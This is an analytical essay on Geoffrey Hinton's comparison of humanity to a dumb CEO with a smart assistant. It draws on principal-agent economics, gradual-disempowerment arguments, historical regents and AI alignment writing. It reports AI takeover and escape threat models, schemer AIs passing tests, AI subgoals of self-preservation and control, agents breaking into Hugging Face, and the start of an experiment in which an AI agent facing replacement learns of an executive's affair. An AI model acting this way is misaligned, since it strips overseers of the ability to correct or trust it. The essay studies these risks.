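# Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of humanity to a dumb CEO with a very smart assistant

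## What Hinton said on the podcast

In June 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compared a possible future with AI much smarter than people to a company with a very dumb chief executive and a very smart executive assistant. In what he called the good scenario, the chief executive says what he wants to do, the assistant makes it work, and the chief executive feels great. In the bad scenario, the assistant asks herself why the company needs the chief executive.

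Hinton worked for about fifty years on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simulated brain cells. For much of that time few other researchers believed in them, but they are the basis of modern AI. He sold his company, DNNresearch, to Google in 2013 and left Google in 2023, worried that bad actors would misuse the technology (Fortune, 2025). Confino (2024) wrote about him in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* when he won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. By then he was as well known for his warnings as for his research.

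### The episode and his estimates

The Diary of a CEO is a podcast on which the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett interviews guests. His conversation with Hinton, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), came out on 16 June 2025 and lasts an hour and a half. The YouTube version, released the same day, has more than nine million views. Hinton was less definite in the conversation than the episode's full title, which ends "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" He told Bartlett that nobody knows yet whether people can make AI systems that do not want to take over, that the effort might be hopeless, and that it would be crazy to go extinct because people hadn't tried.

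Early on, Hinton divided the dangers of AI into two kinds. Most, including all the short-term ones, come from people misusing it, and his examples were cyberattacks, engineered viruses, election manipulation and autonomous weapons. The other danger comes from AI "getting super smart and deciding it doesn't need us". When Bartlett pressed him for odds on this second danger, Hinton placed himself between two people he regards as extreme. Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher who was once a postdoc with Hinton, expects people to stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is confident that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Hinton said he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, but that the figure was "just gut". He went no higher because he thinks people, who are still the ones making these systems, are "pretty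 ingenious" and with enough research might find a way to build them so that they never want to do harm.

More than half an hour later, shortly after the CEO comparison, Bartlett asked how superintelligence would differ from the chatbots of the day. Hinton answered that AI already beat people at chess and Go, and that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had thousands of times more knowledge than any one person but would probably still be worse than Bartlett at interviewing a CEO. Bartlett suggested that superintelligence arrives when AI is better than people at all things. Hinton amended this to AI that is "much smarter than you" and better at almost all things. The word has that meaning from here on.

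Hinton guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years. He said it might come sooner, or might be 50 years away, since training on human data could keep AI from getting much smarter than humans. His estimate of the risk has changed less than his sense of urgency. The following June, Fortune (2026) still reported his estimate as a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on an October 2026 interview, reports his warning that there may be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing.

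### How the comparison came up

Hinton brought up the CEO in a part of the interview about jobs, not while explaining how AI might take over. He had been arguing that AI would replace people in "mundane intellectual labor" much as machines had replaced them in digging ditches. His example was his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the reply it drafts, occasionally tells it to revise something, and finishes in five. The health service therefore needs a fifth as many people to do her work.

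Bartlett then asked what would remain for people once machines had replaced first muscles and then intelligence. Hinton answered that some kinds of creativity might remain for a while, but that the whole idea of superintelligence is that "nothing remains". Bartlett asked what people would end up doing in such a world.

Hinton replied that if the machines "work for us", people will get lots of goods and services for not much effort. Bartlett found this tempting but was uneasy, and mentioned the "cautionary tale in creating more and more ease for humans". He seems to have had something like idleness in mind. Hinton agreed that people needed to work out whether they could make it go well, then went straight into the CEO comparison, which is about who is in charge when machines do all the work rather than about idleness. The comparison's two endings differ in whether the machines work for people,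 the condition Hinton had just set.

Hinton makes the comparison near the end of the chapter "If Muscles and Intelligence Are Replaced, What's Left?", which runs from 43:04 to 44:55 in the chapter list that The Diary Of A CEO published with the podcast. Only a short exchange about when superintelligence might arrive separates the assistant's question from the advertisements that follow the chapter, so at an ordinary speaking pace Hinton begins the comparison at about the 44-minute mark. On YouTube, the chapter starts and ends 17 seconds earlier.

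### The wording

Hinton began with "the nice scenario", in which a company has "a CEO who is very dumb, probably the son of the former CEO". Inheritance explains how such a man came to run a company. Applied to humanity, this suggests that people would be in charge because they were there first, whether or not they were any good at it, although Hinton did not spell this out.

The assistant is "very smart", and her job is to carry out the CEO's wishes. He says "I think we should do this" and she "makes it all work". In any real company, making it work would involve many decisions that he never hears about.

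Hinton then says that the CEO "doesn't understand that he's not really in control", but adds that "in some sense, he is in control" because he "suggests what the company should do". The two remarks are compatible if the CEO sets the company's goals and the assistant runs it. The company pursues his goals for as long as the assistant cooperates, but a CEO that dumb could hardly check her work and would not know what to do if she stopped cooperating. Hinton's niece is in a different position, since she reads the chatbot's letter before she sends it and can tell whether it is any good.

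In the good scenario Hinton describes in this passage, people get what they ask for, feel great, and, like the CEO, wrongly believe they are in charge. He summed it up with "Everything's great". Nothing in the transcripts indicates that he meant this ironically, though it is easy to hear some irony in it.

Hinton describes the bad scenario in one sentence, in which the assistant thinks, "why do we need him?" He does not say whether she then dismisses the CEO, ignores him or kills him, and he does not explain here why an assistant who has been happily making everything work would start to wonder. The question echoes his earlier description of the second kind of danger, AI deciding that it does not need people. Later in the interview he partly answers it by saying that an AI that took over would need people to run the power stations until it had designed machines that could do it.

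Two independent transcripts support this wording. Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025) is a transcript of the podcast audio without speaker names, while the other transcript of The Diary Of A CEO labels each speaker. They contain different mistakes; where Hinton describes life in very unequal societies, for example, one has people living in "rural communities" and the other in "war communities", presumably for "walled communities". Because their mistakes differ, their agreement is some evidence that the wording is accurate. They agree almost completely on the CEO passage, though one has "make" where the other has "makes".

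The transcripts also punctuate the turn to the bad scenario differently, which affects who appears to be speaking. The labelled transcript gives the whole passage to Hinton. The Metacast version has "And the bad scenario?", then a break, then "The bad scenario" again. This looks as if Bartlett asked the question and Hinton picked up his phrase, which would explain the repetition. The speaker labels are too unreliable to settle the matter. A few minutes later, they wrongly assign parts of a recorded answer by Elon Musk, which Bartlett was playing on screen, to Hinton and Bartlett. So Hinton may have added the bad ending only when Bartlett asked for it, although he had already implied that there was one by calling his first picture "the good scenario".

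### What retellings change

Of the roughly one hundred words in the passage, Hinton spends 88 on the good scenario and ten on the bad one. The other four may be Bartlett's. A retelling that treats the comparison mainly as a story about an assistant who turns on her boss therefore reverses Hinton's emphasis. Such a retelling may still be fair to what worries him most, given the rest of the interview, but in this passage he was answering a question about what life would be like if things went well.

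Small changes in wording also matter. Calling the assistant "brilliant" only strengthens "very smart", but calling the CEO "weak" changes the idea. Hinton's CEO is dumb. Nothing indicates that he lacks authority, and the company does what he suggests. His problem is that he understands too little of what is done in his name, which more power would not fix.

Hinton may think the good scenario would be unstable, and one can argue that it would be, but he presented the good and bad scenarios as two different ways things could go and gave no timetable for either. He also did not use the word "eventually." A version in which the assistant eventually asks why she needs the boss turns the good scenario into a stage before the bad one.

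Some summaries of the episode lose the point of the comparison or omit it. In Video Highlight's *Godfather of AI*, a machine-made summary, the CEO "relies heavily on a smart executive assistant", which raises questions about "control and dependency". That description would fit many competent executives. It omits the CEO's stupidity, his false belief that he is in control, the division into good and bad scenarios, and the assistant's question. Madan (2025), in *7 Key Highlights from Geoffrey Hinton on Superintelligent AI*, published three days after the episode, leaves out the comparison entirely. Her section on superintelligence covers only the danger that an AI might see humanity as a hindrance to its goals, and doesn't mention that Hinton also described a version that goes well.

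Hinton gave a range for the risk of human extinction, with 20% at the top, and called it a gut feeling. But in its show notes, The Diary Of A CEO advertised an explanation of "why there's a real 20% chance" of extinction.

### The chicken and the tiger cub

A little over ten minutes before the CEO comparison, Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". Bartlett brought up his French bulldog, Pablo, who has no idea where his owner goes in the morning or what he does there. Hinton agreed that the gap between people and a superior intelligence would be like that.

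Hinton was already known for comparing AI to a tiger cub. Nolan (2025) had reported on the comparison in April, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. On the podcast, Hinton told Bartlett to forget about intelligence and think about physical strength. A tiger cub is cuddly and interesting to watch, but its owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill him when it grows up, because it could do so in seconds. When Bartlett asked, Hinton confirmed that the cub represents today's AI.

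The chicken and tiger images are both about being at the mercy of something more powerful. The chicken does not give the farmer instructions, and people do not keep tigers to get work done. The CEO has handed his work to someone who can do it far better, and he benefits from this every day. Hinton had mentioned one other case in which the less intelligent party gets its way, a baby and its mother, and he later made it into a proposal for how to build AI, but the baby has not delegated anything. Of the images in the episode, only the CEO comparison shows people giving up control by asking for help and getting it. Bartlett described an AI agent in a similar way after the advertisements. He had told it to order drinks to the studio, and a man arrived with them five minutes later.

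## How the argument reaches loss of control

Hinton's hundred words contain two endings and very little of the reasoning that connects them. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. The boss sets the aims and the assistant chooses the means. Hinton states this.
2. The boss cannot judge her work. Hinton leaves this unsaid, but it follows from making one of them "very dumb" and the other "very smart".
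3. Control passes to her while he keeps the title. Hinton states this, and adds that the boss is still in control "in some sense".
4. The boss's welfare now depends on what she wants. Hinton leaves this unsaid, although what she wants is the only thing that differs between his two scenarios.
5. She may come to want him gone. Hinton puts this as a question in her head and gives no reason for it here.
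6. He could not stop her. Hinton says this about superintelligence a little over ten minutes earlier, and not about the CEO.

### Formal and real authority

None of the first four steps is specific to AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how people in ordinary organisations can have the right to decide (formal authority) without effective control over decisions (real authority). Shareholders have limited control over their boards, top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals, and a country's president actually controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Even people who are not dumb can lack real authority because they know less about the matter than those who report to them.

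In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the assistant) can carry out one project from a list. The projects look alike at first and some would do serious damage, so someone who knows nothing about them is better off choosing none than picking at random. The boss investigates the projects and, with probability E, learns exactly what each would bring; otherwise he learns nothing. The assistant does the same and succeeds with probability e. The boss's favourite project would bring him a benefit B, while the assistant's favourite would bring him αB on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If only two projects are worth considering, α is the probability that they prefer the same one.

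A boss who has learned enough picks his own favourite, whatever she recommends. If only the assistant has learned enough, she recommends her favourite and he approves it, because he expects to gain more from it than from doing nothing. If neither knows enough, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of his effort, which Aghion and Tirole subtract, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.05 and e is 0.95. The boss then chooses for himself 5% of the time and approves the assistant's choice about 90% of the time. If α is 0.9, he gets about 0.86B, which is close to the best he could get. If α is 0.1, he gets about 0.14B. A boss who learned enough half the time would depend much less on α, getting about 0.93B in the first case and 0.55B in the second. As his knowledge approaches zero and hers becomes complete, the amount he gets approaches αB, so it depends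 almost entirely on whether she happens to want what he wants.

The formal right to decide is worth little to the boss. Aghion and Tirole work out what he would get if he gave the assistant that right. If both of them still know as much as before, keeping the right is worth Ee(1 − α)B to him. In the example, that is about half a percent of B when α is 0.9 and about 4% when α is 0.1. Being able to overrule her helps him only when both of them know the consequences and they disagree, which is rare if he rarely knows the consequences.

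Hinton's CEO seems to have been born ignorant, but a clever one could reach the same position through a series of sensible decisions. In the model, the boss decides how hard to study the projects, and the benefit he gets from raising E is (1 − αe)B per unit. With an assistant as able as the one in the example, that comes to 0.145B if α is 0.9 and 0.905B if α is 0.1. So a boss has the least reason to check when his assistant is both able and trustworthy. She also works harder the less he interferes.

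The boss in the model knows α, but Hinton's CEO has to guess it, largely from results that the assistant reports to him. Aghion and Tirole also assume, in the basic version, that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. They note that if some projects would, he can still use his authority by withholding approval until she shows that hers wouldn't. That protects him only if he can verify what she shows him, and a very dumb CEO with a very smart assistant probably can't.

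A more basic limit is that the assistant in the model never disobeys. When the boss overrules her, she accepts his decision. The model can therefore explain how he comes to depend on her wishes, but not how she could get rid of him.

### Losing control when things go well

If α is close to 1, the CEO gets nearly everything he asks for. He can still direct the company, in that it does what he suggests, but he cannot correct it because he would not recognise a mistake. He is also unaware that he cannot correct it. So even in the good scenario he has, in one sense, lost control, although he is comfortable.

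*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could end up in the CEO's position without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, since economic power shapes politics and culture. People might be prosperous and nominally in charge for some of this time, like the CEO. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

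In Hinton's picture, the boss is safe as long as the assistant is well disposed towards him. For Kulveit and colleagues, though, much of his safety came from the company needing him to run. Once the company can run without him, it may gradually stop serving his interests, even if no assistant ever asks why he is there.

Fortunato (2026) argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that people would let this happen because each step is reasonable taken alone. An AI agent does a narrow task well, so its users give it more tools and check on it less, and a firm that holds back loses ground to its competitors. Together, these decisions separate "formal human authority from effective human control". Hinton similarly said on the podcast that he expected no slowdown because AI is too useful for too many things, and because China would not slow down if the United States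 did. In his comparison, the CEO could dismiss his assistant early on, but he would then have to compete with CEOs who kept theirs.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described much the same future. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he imagined society relying on AI systems it cannot really understand and veering off in a strange direction "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

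*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while people could still check most of what AI does, E would stay high and the boss would keep much of his real authority. But a wide and lasting gap in knowledge is enough for him to lose that authority, even if progress eventually stops.

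One could also argue that the CEO has not lost anything important. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and leaves the route to the driver without putting the driver in charge of their life. On this view, setting aims is the control that matters, and the CEO has given up only tasks he would do badly. Hinton's remark that "in some sense, he is in control" is consistent with this view.

The taxi passenger, though, can see whether the car has arrived at the right place, and if it hasn't, he can complain to people who understand driving at least as well as the driver does. The CEO can't check his assistant's work in these ways. His aims also leave many decisions open. "Increase profits" doesn't settle whom to dismiss or which risks to take, and whoever settles these things decides much of what the company is like. The CEO also forms his aims from what the assistant tells him, and even in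 Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses which findings to pass on. Setting aims therefore gives the boss real control only while someone on his side can tell whether the company is meeting them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should deliberately put themselves in something like the CEO's position. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same goes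 for other decisions AI makes better.

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The outcome they reject looks much like the one Hinton called the good scenario.

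Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks the second could save many lives, but he would slow or stop it in some circumstances, such as when AI helps develop more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

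Amodei's distinction resembles the one between aims and means. It is reasonable, though the CEO comparison shows where it might fail. Hinton's CEO keeps authority over his company but delegates tasks until there are none left that he understands. Much therefore depends on whether people can judge the results. They can see whether a car has arrived safely, and clinical trials can show whether a drug works. They may find it much harder to tell whether software that trains the next AI system does only what they intended, which is roughly where Amodei asks for supervision.

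Amodei also argued that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Aghion and Tirole's formula cannot capture this, because it counts only what the boss gets out of each decision. If deciding for oneself is valuable in itself, the CEO loses something even when α is 1 and every project turns out as he would have wished.

It is unclear how many people in the industry favour a handover. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, speaks of a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people share it because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who sees no alternative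 to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI and prefers it to everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Much of this evidence consists of anonymous remarks and inferences about what people meant. It is decent evidence that some people who build AI expect to end up like Hinton's CEO, but weaker evidence that they want to.

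### Why the assistant might want him gone

So far the assistant has only been good at her job. Hinton's remarks elsewhere about subgoals, which a system pursues because they help with the goal it was given, suggest why she might turn against the boss. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals", to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Fortune). The underlying argument is that very different final goals call for some of the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it under the name "instrumental convergence".

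The assistant can have a reason to take control from the CEO even if she does not resent him. If her job is to raise sales, she cannot do it once he dismisses her, and she can do it better if he cannot overrule her, so his power to correct her is an obstacle to the goal he gave her.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic in which Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In his example, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in. Greater intelligence would therefore remove the danger that the assistant misunderstands the boss's instructions, but an assistant can understand what the boss meant without caring about it.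 Hinton said that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

Wanting control is also different from wanting the boss gone. An assistant who wants control has a reason to take away the boss's power to interfere, but she can do that without removing him. She needs a further reason to remove him, for instance that he might regain his power or that he uses up resources she could use. Hinton seems to accept something like this. He said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task made that essential, but that much of the time "it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. On this account, people would lose control even to a system that wished them well, and its goodwill would affect only what happened to them afterwards. Evidence is needed to settle whether real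 assistants, human or artificial, behave this way.

### Why he could not stop her

In The Singju Post's transcript of the episode, Hinton suggests that a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people would probably use something biological, such as a very contagious, very lethal and very slow virus that would infect everyone before anyone noticed. He then says there are so many possible methods that it is "not worth speculating" about them. He thinks people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted them gone, so research should aim to ensure that it never wants this.

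Two months later in Las Vegas, he applied this to plans for keeping AI submissive. According to ABC 17 News, he said the systems will have "all sorts of ways to get around that" and warned that they might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

Hinton asserts this step more than he argues for it. He infers it from the gap in intelligence, yet he also told Bartlett that people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves, which is a reason to doubt both that they would lose control and that they would keep it. Intelligence alone does not give anyone power. A brilliant assistant on her first day, with no staff and no access to the accounts, could do the CEO little harm. By the time Hinton's assistant asks her question, she has been making everything work, perhaps for years, and she already controls the company's money and records and directs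 its people. The boss cannot stop her because he has already handed her the means he would need to do it, a reason that is implicit in the comparison but that Hinton did not give.

That reason also suggests that the CEO could have stopped the assistant earlier by withholding some of those means from her. Hinton's claim concerns a superintelligence that already exists and wants people gone, and it leaves open how much access people should give to earlier systems. Hinton still puts most of his hope in what the assistant wants. His later proposal that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby is an attempt to settle that before the assistant takes over the work.

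## Whether the assistant would turn on the boss

### Staff who are smarter than their leader

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also expects AI to become smarter than people and also pictures it as an employee, but he doesn't think it would want to replace the boss. In a 2023 social media post, he argued that people who fear this confuse intelligence with dominance. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of those staff have no desire to take over. He thinks evolution gave the drive to dominate to animals that live in hierarchies, such as baboons and wolves, but not to orangutans, which are clever but not social. AI, he argues, will have the drives that people give it. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes his conclusion that people will make AI resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

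LeCun has since described a working life much like Hinton's good scenario. He expects that "everyone is going to be a boss", managing AI agents instead of people, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In LeCun's version, though, the boss needs a sense of strategy, which Hinton's CEO may not have.

When Hinton said in August 2025 that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby, LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as wanting to build AI that can act only "towards completing objectives we give them", within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two broad guardrails he has in mind, subservience to humans and empathy, and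 says many others are simple rules such as not running people over.

The example of human staff supports this view less than it seems to. A minister's clever adviser may lack ambition, but she also wants her salary and could go to prison for fraud. If she tried to push the minister out, the party or the prime minister could step in. She is also only somewhat cleverer than the minister and could do little without other people's help. Her loyalty therefore doesn't show what she would do without these restraints. A superintelligence would be far more capable than she is, and it might have little reason to care about pay or prison. It also wouldn't need a drive to dominate, since the subgoals Hinton describes could give it a reason to take control.

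LeCun could answer that a well-designed AI needs no outside restraints because it can't act against its guardrails. But nobody has built a superintelligence like that, and he does not think today's language models are built that way. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he called for systems that are safe by design, not by fine-tuning, the extra training used to adjust a language model's behaviour. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous". His company, AMI Labs, is working on AI that can make such predictions. Even if it succeeds, someone will have to define subservience and empathy precisely enough for a machine to follow them in situations nobody foresaw, which is much harder than defining running someone over.

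In October 2026, LeCun said he had no concerns about that year's incidents of AI agents going rogue, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed what he called leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. But if the agents were following instructions, they still attacked another company, which OpenAI did not want. A better sandbox is also an outside restraint, and Hinton doubts that such restraints will hold something much smarter than the people who build them.

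LeCun's better argument is that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and rule humanity. 박 (2026) reports it in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean article on LeCun's visit to Seoul that month. If he is right, people will be able to find and fix disobedience in weaker assistants before they depend on stronger ones. This would help a great deal if the stronger assistants failed in the same ways, but much less if they failed in new ways.

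### What economists expect agents to take

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that smarter agents are worse for the people they work for. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described AI systems gaining influence until people could no longer steer their society. Hanson treated this as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains an agent can make because neither the person she works for nor rival agents can see everything she knows and does. For example, an assistant who pads her expenses collects such a rent.

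Hanson thinks it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an assistant produces 100 and keeps 10 that the boss never meant her to have, he gets 90. A far abler assistant who produces 1,000 would then keep about 100 and leave him 900. He would end up worse off than without her only if her takings grew faster than her output, and Hanson knows of no support for this in the large literature on agency problems. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet they typically predict modest rents. Hanson also gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child does better with smarter managers.

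Hanson lists other factors that economists have found make agency problems worse, including actions hidden from both the principal and other agents, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Hinton's CEO sees little of what his assistant does and has no second assistant to tell him about it. So even by Hanson's list he has reason to worry, although the assistant's intelligence is not one of the reasons.

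Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that as of 2020 economists had studied very little that resembled the situation that worries Christiano and others. The agents in principal-agent models may be perfectly rational, but the principals usually are too. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

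Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The boss may be unable to see whether his assistant is shirking, but he knows that she could shirk and can design her pay accordingly. Since a very smart assistant would be dangerous largely because she could do things that had not occurred to him, Carlier and Davidson conclude that these models assume the danger away and so cannot be used to show that it is small.

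Agency rents also measure only part of what could go wrong. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, economists would not count his loss as an agency rent. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expects AI systems to collect ordinary rents, not unusually high ones, and to use the resulting influence later, perhaps against people. Hinton's bad scenario could happen in the same way, even if the assistant had never cheated the CEO on any task.

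Economists also usually assume in their models that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson suggest that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly notice and stop using them. But Hinton's CEO already wrongly believes he is in control, so he might be slow to notice.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that existing models are weak evidence either way, though new ones might help to estimate how much AI systems could take. Hanson disagreed in the comments on their post, writing that critics can dismiss any economic theory by pointing to its assumptions. He added that principals in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents might do, so those who think AI is different should produce a model that shows it. The reply was that the break with past experience does count against the more extreme scenarios, but would follow fairly naturally from a sudden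 and massive gap in intelligence.

Researchers have begun to apply principal-agent theory to AI agents that may have goals of their own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to systems in which one AI agent supervises others. The principal in these systems is an AI, so this is still not a model of a very dumb boss.

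Hanson's objection works against the claim that a smarter assistant is always a worse one, but Hinton does not claim this, and his good scenario depends on the assistant being very smart. The modest rents that Hanson cites come from models in which bosses understand their situation and courts work. These results offer the CEO some reassurance while he still has those protections, but are little guide to what happens once he has lost them.

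### Rulers and their servants

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered Hanson's example of the child monarch with real ones. Edward V of England was a boy when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, while political history includes many places where nobody could punish them. One reader objected that a list of deposed children doesn't show how many regents behaved well, or whether child rulers fared worse than adults. The examples show that such betrayals have happened, but not how likely they are.

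Whether a powerful servant keeps a powerless master may depend on how useful the master still is. By the early eighth century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks reigned while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, governed and led the army. When one king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty. After Charles died, his sons Pepin and Carloman faced revolts, and in 743 they put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne to strengthen their position. Pepin later found a better source of legitimacy in the pope. By the traditional account, he asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for a man without power to be called king, and Zachary replied that the man who had the power should have the title. In 751 Pepin deposed Childeric, sent him to a monastery and became king.

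The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 and never abolished the throne, though the emperors in Kyoto had almost no say in government. The emperor appointed the shogun, which helped justify the shogun's rule over the other lords, so abolishing the throne would have weakened his claim to their obedience. Keeping a powerless court also cost little. The emperors outlasted the shoguns because the lords who overthrew the shogunate acted in the emperor's name.

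Childeric and the emperors depended on servants whom they could not have stopped. Pepin found another way to get what Childeric gave him, but the shoguns found no substitute for the emperors. An AI that had taken over most of the work might keep people for as long as it needed their signatures, their legal ownership of companies or, as Hinton said, their labour in the power stations. It might later find replacements for these. The Japanese case also matches only half of the good scenario, because the emperors kept their throne but the shoguns did not govern according to their wishes. People would get what they want from a superintelligence only if it cared about what they want, and being useful to it would not ensure that.

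### How the boss chose her

Hinton does not explain how the CEO found his assistant. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had earlier told a similar story that starts with the hiring, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old with no trusted adult inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make a parent's decisions, such as which school to choose. Among the many applicants, the "saints" sincerely want to help, the "sycophants" will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions, and the "schemers" want the company for their own purposes.

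The child cannot see CVs or call former employers, so must devise a test. Cotra considers three. The child could ask candidates to explain their plans, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good business plan from one that only sounds good. The child could pick whoever makes the same decisions the child would, but a company run on an eight-year-old's decisions would soon fail. Or the child could give each candidate a trial period and keep the one who produces the best results. This seems the most sensible test, but a sycophant could pass it by making the results look good, and a schemer could pass it by working hard until she had the job.

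The tests fail because all three kinds of candidate have a reason to pass them. If one applicant in ten is a saint and everyone passes, then one in ten of those who pass is a saint, and the child has learned nothing. A cleverer child could set a test that some schemers would fail, but the tests become less useful as the gap between the child and the candidates grows. Similarly, the CEO who "feels great" in Hinton's comparison could have any of the three as his assistant, including a schemer who hasn't yet turned on him.

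Cotra's story is an analogy for how developers train AI models. They adjust a neural network until it performs well, but mostly can't tell from its inner workings why it does. She describes a network that learns to recognise made-up objects called "thneebs" from examples that are all red and all the same shape. The network may learn to look for red things, while a person would look for the shape, and both would get a perfect score until a red object of another shape turned up. Similarly, a model that people reward for being helpful might come to want to help them, to want their approval, or to want something else it gets by being helpful.

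The story makes the problem look harder than it is in one respect. A reader pointed out to Ajeya Cotra that developers in effect raise the adults as well as hire them, and could watch for bad signs while a model is still weak. Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, suggests that the child could limit what the new manager is allowed to do, or have the candidates criticise each other so that the child only has to check simple facts. According to Cotra, pessimists reply that schemers might gain more by cooperating with each other than by exposing one another. She does not claim to know which kind of model will result from training, and notes that some researchers doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals at all.

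### What AI models have done

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, which describes an experiment that put AI models in much the same position as Hinton's assistant. Sixteen models from several developers each played Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the best-known version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was turning to a more global strategy. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a model that shared the new strategy, and that Kyle was having an affair.

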